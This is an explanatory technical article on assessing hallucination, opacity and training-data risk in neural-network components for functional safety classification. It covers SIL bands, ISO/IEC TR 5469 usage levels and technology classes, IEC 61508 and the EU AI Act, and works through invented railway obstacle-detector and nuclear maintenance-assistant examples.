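# Assessing hallucination, opacity and training-data risk in deep learning components for safety classification

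## The architectures, the three risks and the language of functional safety

A deep learning component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained multi-layer neural network. It may be a camera unit that finds obstacles on a railway line, or a program that summarises years of maintenance notes. Before such a component goes into a train or a power station, someone has to classify it for safety by deciding what harm its failure could cause and, from that, how strong the evidence for it must be. The rules for doing this were developed for relays, valves and hand-written programs. They suit neural networks poorly, mostly because of how developers build these networks.

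Two invented systems serve as running examples: a railway obstacle detector that watches the track through a camera, and an assistant that summarises maintenance records at a nuclear plant.

### How training fixes behaviour

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes them through layers of multiplication and addition. The designer reads the resulting numbers as a label, a forecast or a word. A simple non-linear step between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero, keeps them from reducing to a single layer. Engineers call the multipliers weights. A small network has thousands of them and a large language model has billions.

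The weights start out random. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the wanted answer and computes one number for the size of the mistake, the loss. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, and the program moves each weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a network has a single weight of 0.5 and outputs the weight times the input, an input of 2 gives an output of 1. If the wanted answer is 3, the squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to the weight is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. Real training repeats this step an enormous number of times, adjusting all the weights at once, and nobody picks any weight by hand.

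The target answer can come from a person who labelled the example or from the data themselves, as when a language model has to predict the next word of an existing text. In reinforcement learning, a reward for reaching a goal replaces the target answer.

When training ends, developers usually freeze the weights. The network is then a fixed function, so the same input gives the same output scores. Language systems often pick each word partly at random, so their wording can still vary from run to run. Some products keep learning in service. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, mostly leaves these aside because a safety argument would have to cover every change the system might later undergo, which NCC Group considers infeasible in most cases.

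### What each architecture does with its input

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter keeps the same weights at every position, so it responds to a pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears. For example, a filter with three rows of −1, 0, 1 might cover nine pixels whose rows each read 10, 10, 90, with dark ground on the left and a bright post on the right. The network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the results. Each row gives −10 + 0 + 90 = 80, so the patch scores 240, which marks a strong vertical edge. A patch of even brightness scores 0. In fog, the rows showing the same post might read 40, 40, 60, which lowers the score to 60. Whether 60 is enough to detect the post depends on the later layers, which apply further filters to these scores and combine edges into outlines and then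 whole objects. The weights in those layers are also learned from the images the developers had available for training.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. In the simplest version

hₜ = tanh(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the new reading, hₜ₋₁ the old state, and W, U and b are weights that stay the same at every step. The tanh function squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. Whatever the network retains of the past has to fit into h, and plain RNNs lose old information quickly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates, trained multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory to keep or overwrite. Vibration readings from a pump suit this design. So do the paths of moving road users, a use that the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*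 (2025) mentions.

A graph neural network works on items and the links between them, such as track sections joined by points, or tanks and pumps joined by pipes. Each item, or node, starts with its own numbers. In one round of message passing, the network sums or averages the numbers from each node's direct neighbours and combines the result with the node's own numbers, using the same weights for every node. After two rounds, a node's numbers also reflect its neighbours' neighbours. If the graph is built from a plant drawing that omits a pipe, the network passes no messages along that pipe.

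A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or patches of an image. For each token, it computes how much each of the others should count. Trained weights turn each token into three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query with another's key gives a score s. The softmax function divides each eˢ by the sum of all the eˢ terms, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. The token's new content is the average of the values, weighted by these attention weights.

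Suppose a maintenance note reads "pump leaked, valve held, it was replaced". For the token "it", let the scores be 2 for "pump", 1 for "valve" and 0 for "leaked", leaving out the other tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of the information added to "it" therefore comes from "pump" and about a quarter from "valve". Real transformers first divide the scores by a scaling factor, and they run many such calculations in parallel in each of many layers. A language model ends with a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The calculation is the same whether the chosen token repeats the maintenance note or departs from it.

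### Hallucination, opacity and training-data risk

A hallucination is output content that looks valid but is false or unsupported by the input. The National Academies cite systems that put non-existent information into a medical summary. Giving a real object the wrong label is an error rather than a hallucination. In 2018, such an error delayed the braking of a self-driving Uber test car, which killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's perception software had switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

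The distinction between errors and hallucinations concerns testing, not the severity of the outcome. An assessor can find errors by comparing labels with the truth, but must look for hallucinations by checking whether each piece of output has a basis in the input, because no test set lists everything that is absent. Some cases are borderline. For example, detection engineers would call a box around empty track a false positive, but under the definition above it is a hallucination because the object is fabricated.

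Writers disagree about the word "hallucination". In medicine it means a perception without a stimulus, and language models don't perceive anything, so some prefer "confabulation" or "fabrication". Others object that all these words imply a malfunction, when the network produces true sentences by the same process. NCC Group keep the word but give some support to the second objection. They describe a language model's output as a statistical projection of likely continuations, and warn that its fluency leads people to credit the model with an understanding it lacks. They describe hallucinations as "plausible yet wrong", which is narrower than the definition used here because it excludes a detail that a summary adds without support from the record but that happens to be right. An assessor should count that as a hallucination too, because the next such detail may be wrong.

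Opacity is the lack of a human-checkable account of why a network gives the output it gives. A developer can have every weight and still lack such an account. Anyone can read the edge filter above, but a working network stacks thousands of filters with non-linear steps in between. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) attribute the difficulty to this kind of depth in *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review of how transformers fail. Attention weights do not reliably show which words mattered, so a weight of 0.67 on "pump" is poor evidence that the word drove the answer. In experiments that Mondal and Jagtap review, Jain and colleagues replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and the prediction hardly changed.

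Training-data risk is the chance that wrong or incomplete data will cause the network to behave wrongly. The National Academies describe a classifier that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. Wrong labels also cause errors, as does imbalanced data, because training favours the common cases, which contribute most to the average loss. Distribution shift is a related problem, in which the data a model was trained on differs from the data it receives in use. For example, models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines.

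The three risks take a different form in each architecture. These are typical ones:

| Architecture | Hallucination | Opacity | Training-data risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | An obstacle reported on empty track; invented detail in a sharpened image | Early filters are readable, deeper ones blend thousands of earlier scores | Background learned along with the object; weather missing from the pictures |
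| RNN | A normal-looking forecast after the sensor has died; words transcribed from silence | One state holds the whole history in numbers without assigned meanings | Sequences from healthy machines only, so that no failure appears in them |
| Graph network | A predicted link between items that have none | Messages from many nodes blend after a few rounds | An outdated drawing with missing or false links |
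| Transformer | A fluent statement with no basis in the record | Attention weights suggest reasons that may not be the real ones | False or one-sided text; equipment that the text hardly mentions |

### Hazards, failures and integrity levels

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with protective functions that have to work when needed. Its general standard is IEC 61508. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies the standard's vocabulary to AI. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event.

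These terms are easy to apply to the invented obstacle detector. The moving train is the hazard, hitting something on the track is the hazardous event, and detecting the object and braking in time is the safety function. The terms are harder to apply to the invented maintenance assistant, because it operates no equipment. Yet if its summary reports a valve test that never took place, an engineer may leave a faulty valve in service. ISO/IEC use a usage level to grade how directly a component can affect a safety function, and a technology class to grade how far the technology can be shown to meet the existing standards.

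Engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures come from wear and tear and happen at unpredictable times, but their rates can be measured over many identical parts. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in design, data or process and recurs whenever that cause is met. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on workplace safety, gives the example of a specification error that makes a system fail under one particular combination of inputs. Installing a spare part does not fix such an error, because the replacement has the same flaw. Engineers worried mainly about random failures when safety functions ran on hardware alone, and turned their attention to systematic ones when software came into use.

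A frozen network that misses a person in a foggy picture will miss the person every time it receives that picture, so its failures are systematic in principle. NCC Group accept this but add that nobody can list the inputs that trigger these failures, and that in practice it makes more sense to treat them as if they were random.

That approach is reasonable, but the resulting failure rate depends on both the network and its surroundings. If a hypothetical detector misses 1 obstacle in 100 in fog and none in clear air, it will miss 1 in 5,000 on a line where 2% of obstacles appear in fog and 1 in 500 on a line where 20% do, with the same weights. A worn relay's failure rate would not rise tenfold just because it was measured on a different line.

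The safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must work, from SIL 1 up to SIL 4. For functions in continuous or frequent use, each level has a band of tolerable hazard rates, the maximum acceptable rates of dangerous failure per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train maker Alstom, lists these bands. For functions needed once a year or less, a data sheet from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the corresponding bands, measured as the chance of failure on each demand. The third column below converts the hourly rates into years.

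| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

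Lefebvre Renard and colleagues relay an example from the Copenhagen Metro, where interlocking (the logic that keeps trains off conflicting routes) is a SIL 4 function and vehicle door control is SIL 3. They also equate SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, which is true only near the strict end of the SIL 4 range of failure rates.

The same paper compares these rates with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for and concludes that the models fall short. The comparison mixes units, since accuracy is measured per decision and the hazard rate per hour. If the invented detector meets a real obstacle less than once a year and finds 99 in 100, its failure probability per demand is 10⁻², at the strict edge of SIL 1. For SIL 4 it could miss fewer than 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold improvement, so for the higher levels the paper's conclusion still holds when failures are counted per demand.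 A good enough rate would not be sufficient for a SIL, however. The standard also requires disciplined specification, design, review and testing to guard against systematic failure, and trained networks cause the most trouble with these requirements.

### The missing trace from specification to behaviour

Conventional software assurance relies on requirements traceability, which *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) defines as the ability to follow a requirement's life both forwards and backwards. In the invented railway system, for example, one requirement might be that the brake command goes out within 0.2 seconds of an obstacle report. A designer assigns the requirement to a module, a programmer writes a dozen lines to meet it, and a tester writes a test that cites its number. An assessor can trace the requirement to those lines, or trace any line back to the requirement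 it serves. If the test fails, someone reads the lines and fixes the fault, leaving most of the program unchanged.

Traceability is messier in practice. *ReqToCode* (2026) describes how links kept in separate documents go out of date unnoticed as requirements, code and tests change. It proposes generating a code element for each requirement, so that an outdated link eventually stops the software from building. Requirements are also often untidy from the start. For systems with learned parts, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) finds them scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. It would therefore be unfair to expect perfect traceability from neural networks. But when a link is missing in ordinary code, a competent person can usually restore it by reading the code.

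The detector must recognise a person on the track, but no line of code implements this requirement. Developers collect pictures, annotators draw boxes around the people in them, and training turns the labelled pictures into weights. NCC Group and the National Academies both conclude that the training data have become the specification. They are a poor specification, partly because the pictures may not express what the designer meant by a person, who could be crouching or half hidden behind a signal post. Nobody can trace how the pictures produced the weights either, since no single weight stands for "person" and no single picture accounts for a given weight.

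NCC Group argue that if anyone could specify the right output for every possible input, ordinary code could probably do the job. Training examples will always leave gaps, because nobody can photograph every scene. The National Academies explain that safety across these gaps depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their two answers. NCC Group doubt that real networks behave this way. They expect odd results at points between the tested ones, so passing even many tests is weak evidence of how a network will handle untested inputs.

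Mistakes are also harder to repair. To correct one, developers change the data or the model and retrain, which may change every weight. The new version can fail on pictures that the old one handled, and for all but the simplest models nobody can predict which ones. Developers therefore have to rerun the whole test programme after each correction.

The break affects only part of the system. Programmers wrote the code that loads the image, multiplies the numbers and passes on the result, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, can still prove that this code is free of run-time errors. Engineers mostly have to assess the trained weights by testing the network's outputs.

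The National Academies suggest a partial substitute. Designers first divide the operating domain, the stated conditions under which the component is meant to work, into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario, they specify how much training data they need and how varied it must be, and a separate team gathers its own data to test the result. An assessor could then trace "person on the track, dusk, fog" from the catalogue to the images and then to a measured error rate. This improves on a single accuracy figure but does not explain any particular output. It also depends on the catalogue being complete. Components meant to flag unfamiliar scenes need training data that vary in every way that will matter in service, and the National Academies concede that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

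## Setting the class: what the component does and which technology it uses

Existing standards cover the code around a trained network much better than the trained weights. The seriousness of that gap depends on what the network is used for. A network that can stop a train needs far stronger evidence than one that counts parked wagons, even if their weights are identical. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore classifies a component by usage level, which reflects what the component does, and by technology class, which reflects how well existing standards can be applied to its technology.

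ISO/IEC present the scheme as an example, and it is not binding. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021), a survey of standards for workplace AI, points out that technical reports of this kind are purely informative.

### The two invented systems in detail

The invented railway obstacle detector is a CNN that examines pictures from a camera at the front of a train. When it reports an obstacle, the train brakes without waiting for the driver. The detector meets one real obstacle per 10,000 operating hours and misses 1% of them. The railway's limit is below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Counting every missed obstacle as a dangerous failure gives

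1/10,000 per hour × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is ten times the limit. To meet it, the detector would have to miss fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000. In the SIL bands given earlier, the limit corresponds to SIL 3, while the present miss rate reaches only SIL 1. The calculation leaves out false alarms, although braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can also injure passengers.

The actual requirement is stricter, because the camera, the computer and the connection to the brakes can fail too. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes giving the AI only part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures. If the hypothetical network got half of that rate, it would have to miss fewer than 1 obstacle in 2,000.

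The invented maintenance assistant is a large language model at a nuclear plant. It summarises the work orders, test certificates and engineers' notes for a piece of equipment. Plant staff read the summary and decide what to inspect, repair or return to service. The assistant has no connection to the plant's controls. Both invented systems have frozen weights.

### The usage level

ISO/IEC define six usage levels. "Safety-related system" here means the electrical, electronic or programmable equipment that carries out safety functions.

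| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Invented railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network's obstacle report applies the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network checks the braking computer for faults and lights a warning |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the conventional program that applies the brakes |
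| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write a program that warns the driver |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A network recommends speeds, which changes how often the train needs emergency braking |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation and control to have no effect on it | A network on a separate office computer counts parked wagons |

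ISO/IEC also supply a flowchart for the scheme. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin settle the usage level first and then turn to the class. Taken in that order, the definitions lead to these steps:

1. If the AI technology runs inside the safety-related system, the level is A. If it only helps people to develop that system, the level is B.
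2. Within A and B, the possibility of an automated decision separates A1 from A2 and B1 from B2.
3. If the technology is outside the safety function, the assessor looks for indirect effects. Any such effect means level C. Level D needs positive evidence of segregation, such as a sandbox that keeps the AI program away from the safety software.
4. If existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the technology, it belongs to Class I.
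5. If they are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary risk reduction, it belongs to Class II. If no such methods are known, it belongs to Class III.

The border between C and D needs the most care, because tools that advise people tend to fall near it. Flehmig and colleagues designed one such tool for ships taking on compressed hydrogen. It estimates how fast gas is leaking from early sensor readings, then forecasts how the cloud will spread, with confidence bounds, so that operators can act in time. If the gas reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% in air, a conventional controller shuts the transfer down regardless of the forecast. Because the shutdown doesn't depend on the AI, Flehmig and colleagues place the tool at level D.

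Level C looks like the better fit. ISO/IEC's example of level C is a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and the hydrogen tool is meant to let operators avoid the emergency shutdown. A falsely reassuring forecast could raise the demand rate instead. Suppose the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands. If five leaks a year reach the limit instead of one, the expected number of failures rises from 0.001 to 0.005 a year, even though the shutdown system is unchanged. ISO/IEC allow a network of any class, and continued learning in service, at level D but not at level C.

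### The technology class

A single component usually contains elements of different classes. ISO/IEC give the example of the C++ libraries that a neural network runs on, which belong to Class I because engineers can review them systematically like other software. The deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III. An assessor should classify the elements separately, so that nobody treats a library's certification as evidence that the model's weights are trustworthy.

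An annex to TR 5469 reviews whether each technique in the software part of IEC 61508 still works for trained models. Black-box testing, interface testing and configuration management still work. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very hard to apply to the model, and a limit on module size has to become a limit on nodes, connections or layers. Formal proof is possible for parts of the system but hardly for the whole.

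Some of the annex's judgements about what applies to AI are generous. It lists traceability from safety requirements to software architecture as applicable, while ISO/IEC concede in the main text that learned behaviour has no individual specification statements to trace. Both statements can be true, because someone can link a requirement to a diagram of the network's layers. But that link doesn't show how the weights process a foggy image, so an assessor who accepts the diagram as sufficient evidence of traceability has missed the main problem.

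### Why architecture alone does not settle the class

Learned weights do not rule out Class I. ISO/IEC accept that engineers can sometimes analyse and verify the parameters after training, and may then treat the model like conventional software. Take an invented network that warns of an overheating pump. Its inputs are temperature t and pressure p, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output is

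z = 2·max(0, t − 0.2) + max(0, p − 0.5)

The alarm sounds whenever z is above 1. Suppose it must sound at every temperature of 0.8 or more. At t = 0.8 the first term is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and it grows as the temperature rises. The second term cannot be negative, so the alarm sounds at every temperature from 0.8 upwards, whatever the pressure. This proof covers more cases than any test programme could, and it holds even though a training program chose the numbers.

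Nobody can carry out this argument by hand for a language model with billions of weights, and even a much faster proof tool would have no precise property to prove. The pump requirement is an inequality, but there is no comparable formula for "every statement in this summary has support in the maintenance record". A transformer with a few hundred weights that forecasts one pump temperature would have more in common with the small alarm network than with the language model, even though it shares the language model's architecture.

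In its guidance on managing machine learning risks in medical devices, ISO (2026) also separated these cases by excluding devices that use large language models or generative AI.

The level depends on the intended use as well as the network. Suppose the railway copies the invented detector's CNN, unchanged, onto an office computer, where it counts parked wagons in recorded pictures for a stock list. The CNN is at level A1 on the train but at level D in the office, because a wrong count affects only the stock list. If the office later uses the same CNN to find fallen branches for the clearance crew, it moves to level C, because the crew's work affects how many obstacles the trains meet.

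Even the technology class can vary with the use. According to ISO/IEC, both the required properties and the effectiveness of the additional methods depend on the application. In a tunnel with fixed lighting and no weather, a developer might be able to test nearly every kind of scene the CNN will process, and could make a good case for Class II. The same trained network might remain in Class III on an open line with fog, snow and low sun.

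### What each combination requires

The usage level and the technology class together determine how the developer may proceed:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing concepts plus further requirements suited to the usage level | No adequate set of methods known in 2024 |
| D | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts |

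ISO/IEC introduce this table as a qualitative overview of relative risk, although its cells contain treatments and no measure of risk. The burden of evidence clearly rises from Class I to Class III, and the difference between the classes disappears at level D. The other levels are harder to rank. As ISO/IEC note, a diagnostic function can be critical to safety or a minor contributor, so A2 covers a wide range. A level B development tool that puts the same flaw into every train's braking program could do more harm than a faulty level A diagnostic on one train, even though level B sounds more remote from danger.

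The developer of a Class II component therefore still has to find the further requirements and show that they are sufficient. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes the same gap between AI methods and conventional good practice, and says developers should close it with alternative safety arguments. Where no recognised code of practice exists, the IET accepts an argument from first principles, but recommends caution if the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is real.

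ISO/IEC describe two ways to build such an argument. Engineers can analyse the trained model until they understand its behaviour, which is generally the harder way but could in theory bring the model into Class I. Or they can judge the remaining risk indirectly, from how the developers chose the data and trained and tested the model.

### The three-stage realization principle

For the indirect approach, ISO/IEC offer the three-stage realization principle as a way to organise the evidence. The stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction, and the processing and generation of outputs. Knowledge induction is mainly training, but it also includes human knowledge that the designers build in. The principle is meant to give the data their own place in the assessment, because a fault in the data can reach the weights without appearing in any code that a reviewer would read. It doesn't replace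 a development life cycle.

At each stage, the developer starts from desirable properties, turns each property into specific questions, chooses methods to answer them, and derives acceptance criteria. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the example of verifiability, where the questions are how to assess the network's performance and how to determine when verification is complete. To measure performance, the developer has to define a correct output and the range of inputs to evaluate. The criteria can apply to pixels, single images, sequences of images or a whole dataset.

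Applied to the invented detector, the principle might produce entries like these:

| Stage | Property | Question | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Coverage of the operating domain | Do the pictures include people in fog at dusk? | Compare the pictures with the scenario catalogue | A set minimum of separately collected scenes for every scenario |
| Knowledge induction | Robustness | Does a slight change in brightness change the result? | Retest the trained network on altered pictures | A set maximum share of changed results |
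| Processing and outputs | Performance | Does the detector report the obstacle in time to brake? | Replay complete approaches to an obstacle | Fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000 missed |

The last criterion has to count obstacles rather than pictures, because the detector sees each obstacle in a sequence of pictures. Suppose the camera takes two pictures of an obstacle while there is still time to brake, and the network misses the obstacle in 10% of pictures. If the misses were independent, it would miss the obstacle in both pictures 1% of the time. But two pictures taken a moment apart in the same fog are nearly identical, and a frozen network will probably fail on both or on neither. The miss rate per obstacle could then be close to 10%. The 1% assumed for the invented detector is a rate per obstacle, so it is not equivalent to a supplier's figure of 1% per picture.

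The criteria from all three stages are used in an overall acceptance argument, which can take the form of a safety case. ISO/IEC want this argument to agree with a general rule for acceptable risk that doesn't depend on the technology. One such rule is to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. Another, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

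The principle does not set the thresholds. Flehmig and colleagues tried to follow TR 5469 in a real design, and they describe it as an initial guide with gaps where it gives no recommendations.

### KAN's objections

Two German occupational safety experts, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, criticised the scheme while TR 5469 was still a draft. KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, published their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*.

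They object that the usage level does not reflect the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A network that brakes a slow warehouse trolley and one that brakes an express train are both at level A1, although a failure in the trolley might cause a minor injury and a failure in the train could kill hundreds of people.

Braband and Schäbe had already described a method that addresses this. They determine the SIL of an AI system as they would for any other control system, treating it as a black box and considering only the consequences of failure and the other measures that could prevent harm. The trolley might then need SIL 1 and the train SIL 3 or 4, with both still at level A1. The published table is compatible with this method, because its requirements for Class II build on existing risk reduction concepts, which include the SIL. The method works well as long as assessors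 always state the SIL alongside the class, because "A1, Class II" alone does not distinguish the trolley from the train.

Another of KAN's objections is harder to dismiss. The technology class depends on compliance with functional safety standards, but those standards don't properly address AI, which is why TR 5469 was written. A component could therefore move from Class III to Class II because a committee published a document, even if the component's weights stayed the same. This is defensible if the class measures what engineers currently know how to assure, but people will be tempted to misread it as a measure of how dangerous the technology is. An assessor should at least record the date and the editions of the standards behind each class.

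The article also argues that the class takes no account of the technology's particular features, and suggests that Clause 8 of the report would work better as a basis. That clause covers risk factors such as the level of automation, transparency, the complexity of the environment and the maturity of the technology. The published version partly adopts this approach. It describes these factors in a note as highly relevant to the classification, but has no rule for turning, say, low transparency into a class. Two competent assessors could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the invented detector belongs to Class II or Class III.

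### IEC 61508 on AI techniques

The software part of IEC 61508 mentions AI in a table of design techniques, under the heading "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Braband and Schäbe report that the standard does not recommend the technique for SIL 2 to SIL 4. Becker and colleagues quote its status at SIL 1 as "neither recommended nor not recommended". This edition of the standard dates from 2010, before deep networks were widely used in industry.

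People disagree about what this entry covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), a paper on critical infrastructure, treats it as advice against AI in general from SIL 2 upwards. Braband and Schäbe read it more narrowly, because the explanation in another part of the standard concerns AI that forecasts and corrects faults in a control system. They accept that such corrections would make the system unpredictable, but they think the entry was not written for a network that carries out the control function itself, since that network is not reacting to a fault.

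The heading supports the narrow reading, but this helps developers less than it seems to, because the reasons for the advice apply to both cases. According to the 2022 paper, AI may make it harder to show that software is correct, free from design faults, understandable, predictable and testable. All of this applies to a CNN that detects obstacles. Braband and Schäbe propose accepting statistical predictability, with a failure rate for the AI, instead of deterministic behaviour. Such a rate holds only for the mix of conditions in which it was measured, so the developer would also have to justify that mix.

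The coming third edition of IEC 61508 (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*) will probably not settle the matter. In the draft foreword to Part 1, IEC clarify that the scope includes AI as a "software technology class", but they limit the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refer to external guidance. The edition was still going through approval in the second half of 2026. Part 2 had reached the final draft stage by August, and IEC had scheduled the vote on Part 7 to close in November.

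### The successor to TR 5469

More detailed rules will most likely come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. Experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing it together, according to BSI, the British standards body. It began as a single document, but ISO/IEC closed that project in May 2024 and divided the work into three parts. Part 1 contains requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, says developers are to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that apply to their field. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples.

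None of this is a finished rule yet. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, which is the latest step ISO/IEC list for it. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft under development. A developer can use the drafts to see what is coming, but shouldn't claim compliance with them.

### Provisional classes for the two invented systems

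The invented obstacle detector is at usage level A1 because its report triggers the brakes. Its failure limit corresponds to SIL 3. Class II is a reasonable provisional choice for the trained network because people can agree on whether a picture shows an obstacle, so the developer can define a correct output, collect test scenes and measure the miss rate. This choice depends on a bounded operating domain. If the developer cannot say in which weather and light the detector will work, the network belongs to Class III, for which there is no accepted approach at level A1. Classifying the network does not change the detector's failure rate, which is still ten times what the railway allows.

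The railway could lower the usage level to A2 by having the detector light a warning lamp and letting the driver decide whether to brake. But if the driver comes to rely on the lamp, a missed obstacle will be about as dangerous as before.

The invented maintenance assistant is not part of any electronic safety function, which rules out levels A1 and A2, and nobody uses it to develop one, which rules out B1 and B2. It has no connection to the controls, and people make all the decisions. However, its summaries can affect which valves and pumps get repaired, including those that safety functions depend on, and this indirect effect makes it level C rather than D.

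Human decision-making offers less protection here than it seems to. Braband and Schäbe expect assistance systems to need no SIL if a person can always override them. But plant staff can override a statement only if they suspect it is wrong, and a false report of a successful valve test looks just like a true one. ISO/IEC also warn that a person in the loop sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can even increase it. In their example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems needlessly cautious.

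Class III is the safer provisional technology class for the assistant. The assistant can produce an unlimited variety of sentences, no formal specification defines a properly supported summary, and no established method shows that the rate of unsupported statements will stay below a given limit. Class II would become arguable if the plant restricted the assistant to a narrow task and someone could demonstrate such a limit. For now, the assistant has no route to acceptance under this scheme unless the plant can justify level D, even though it only writes text and the detector, which controls a train's brakes, has a possible route.

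Level C also depends on staff using the summary in addition to the plant's existing checks. If they still read the original record before returning a safety valve to service, they can catch a false sentence before it does harm. If they read the summary instead of the record, the assistant becomes part of the check. The ISO/IEC levels don't describe that case well, because they refer to electronic safety systems and the check is a human procedure. The assessor therefore needs to find out how staff use the summaries, and reassess the component if that use changes.

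## How laws and sector rules classify the same component

The ISO/IEC scheme is voluntary, so a developer who follows it must still comply with the law and sector rules, which have their own classes. Most of these classes depend on what the component does and how badly a failure could hurt people. Hallucination, opacity and poor training data usually matter only after the class is set, through the duties that come with it. There are a few exceptions, and an assessor who overlooks them can get the class wrong.

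### The safety component test in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves most of its heavier duties for high-risk systems, which it defines in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as running critical infrastructure. Article 6(1) covers any AI system that is a safety component of a product under one of the EU laws in Annex I, or is such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is an independent check before the product goes on sale. The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

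In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, clarified what counts as a safety component. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat purpose and failure as separate tests. For the purpose test, an assessor reads the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. For the failure test, the assessor uses the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire.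 A system that only schedules the heating meets neither test, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill.

Hallucination affects classification through the failure test. The European Commission counts false positives, false negatives and drifting performance as failures, so a network's report of an obstacle on empty track would count, as would its failure to detect a real one. The class depends on the consequence of a failure rather than its frequency, so a network that hallucinates only once a year is still a safety component if a hallucination can injure someone. However, the Commission excludes failures that are only a theoretical possibility.

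The Omnibus also added an exclusion for systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or quality control. A further paragraph overrides the exclusion where failure "would endanger health and safety". The Commission's draft in places uses a looser test, referring to failures that *could* endanger people. The difference between "would" and "could" hardly matters for a brake, but it may determine the class of an advisory tool, whose mistakes cause harm only if a person acts on them.

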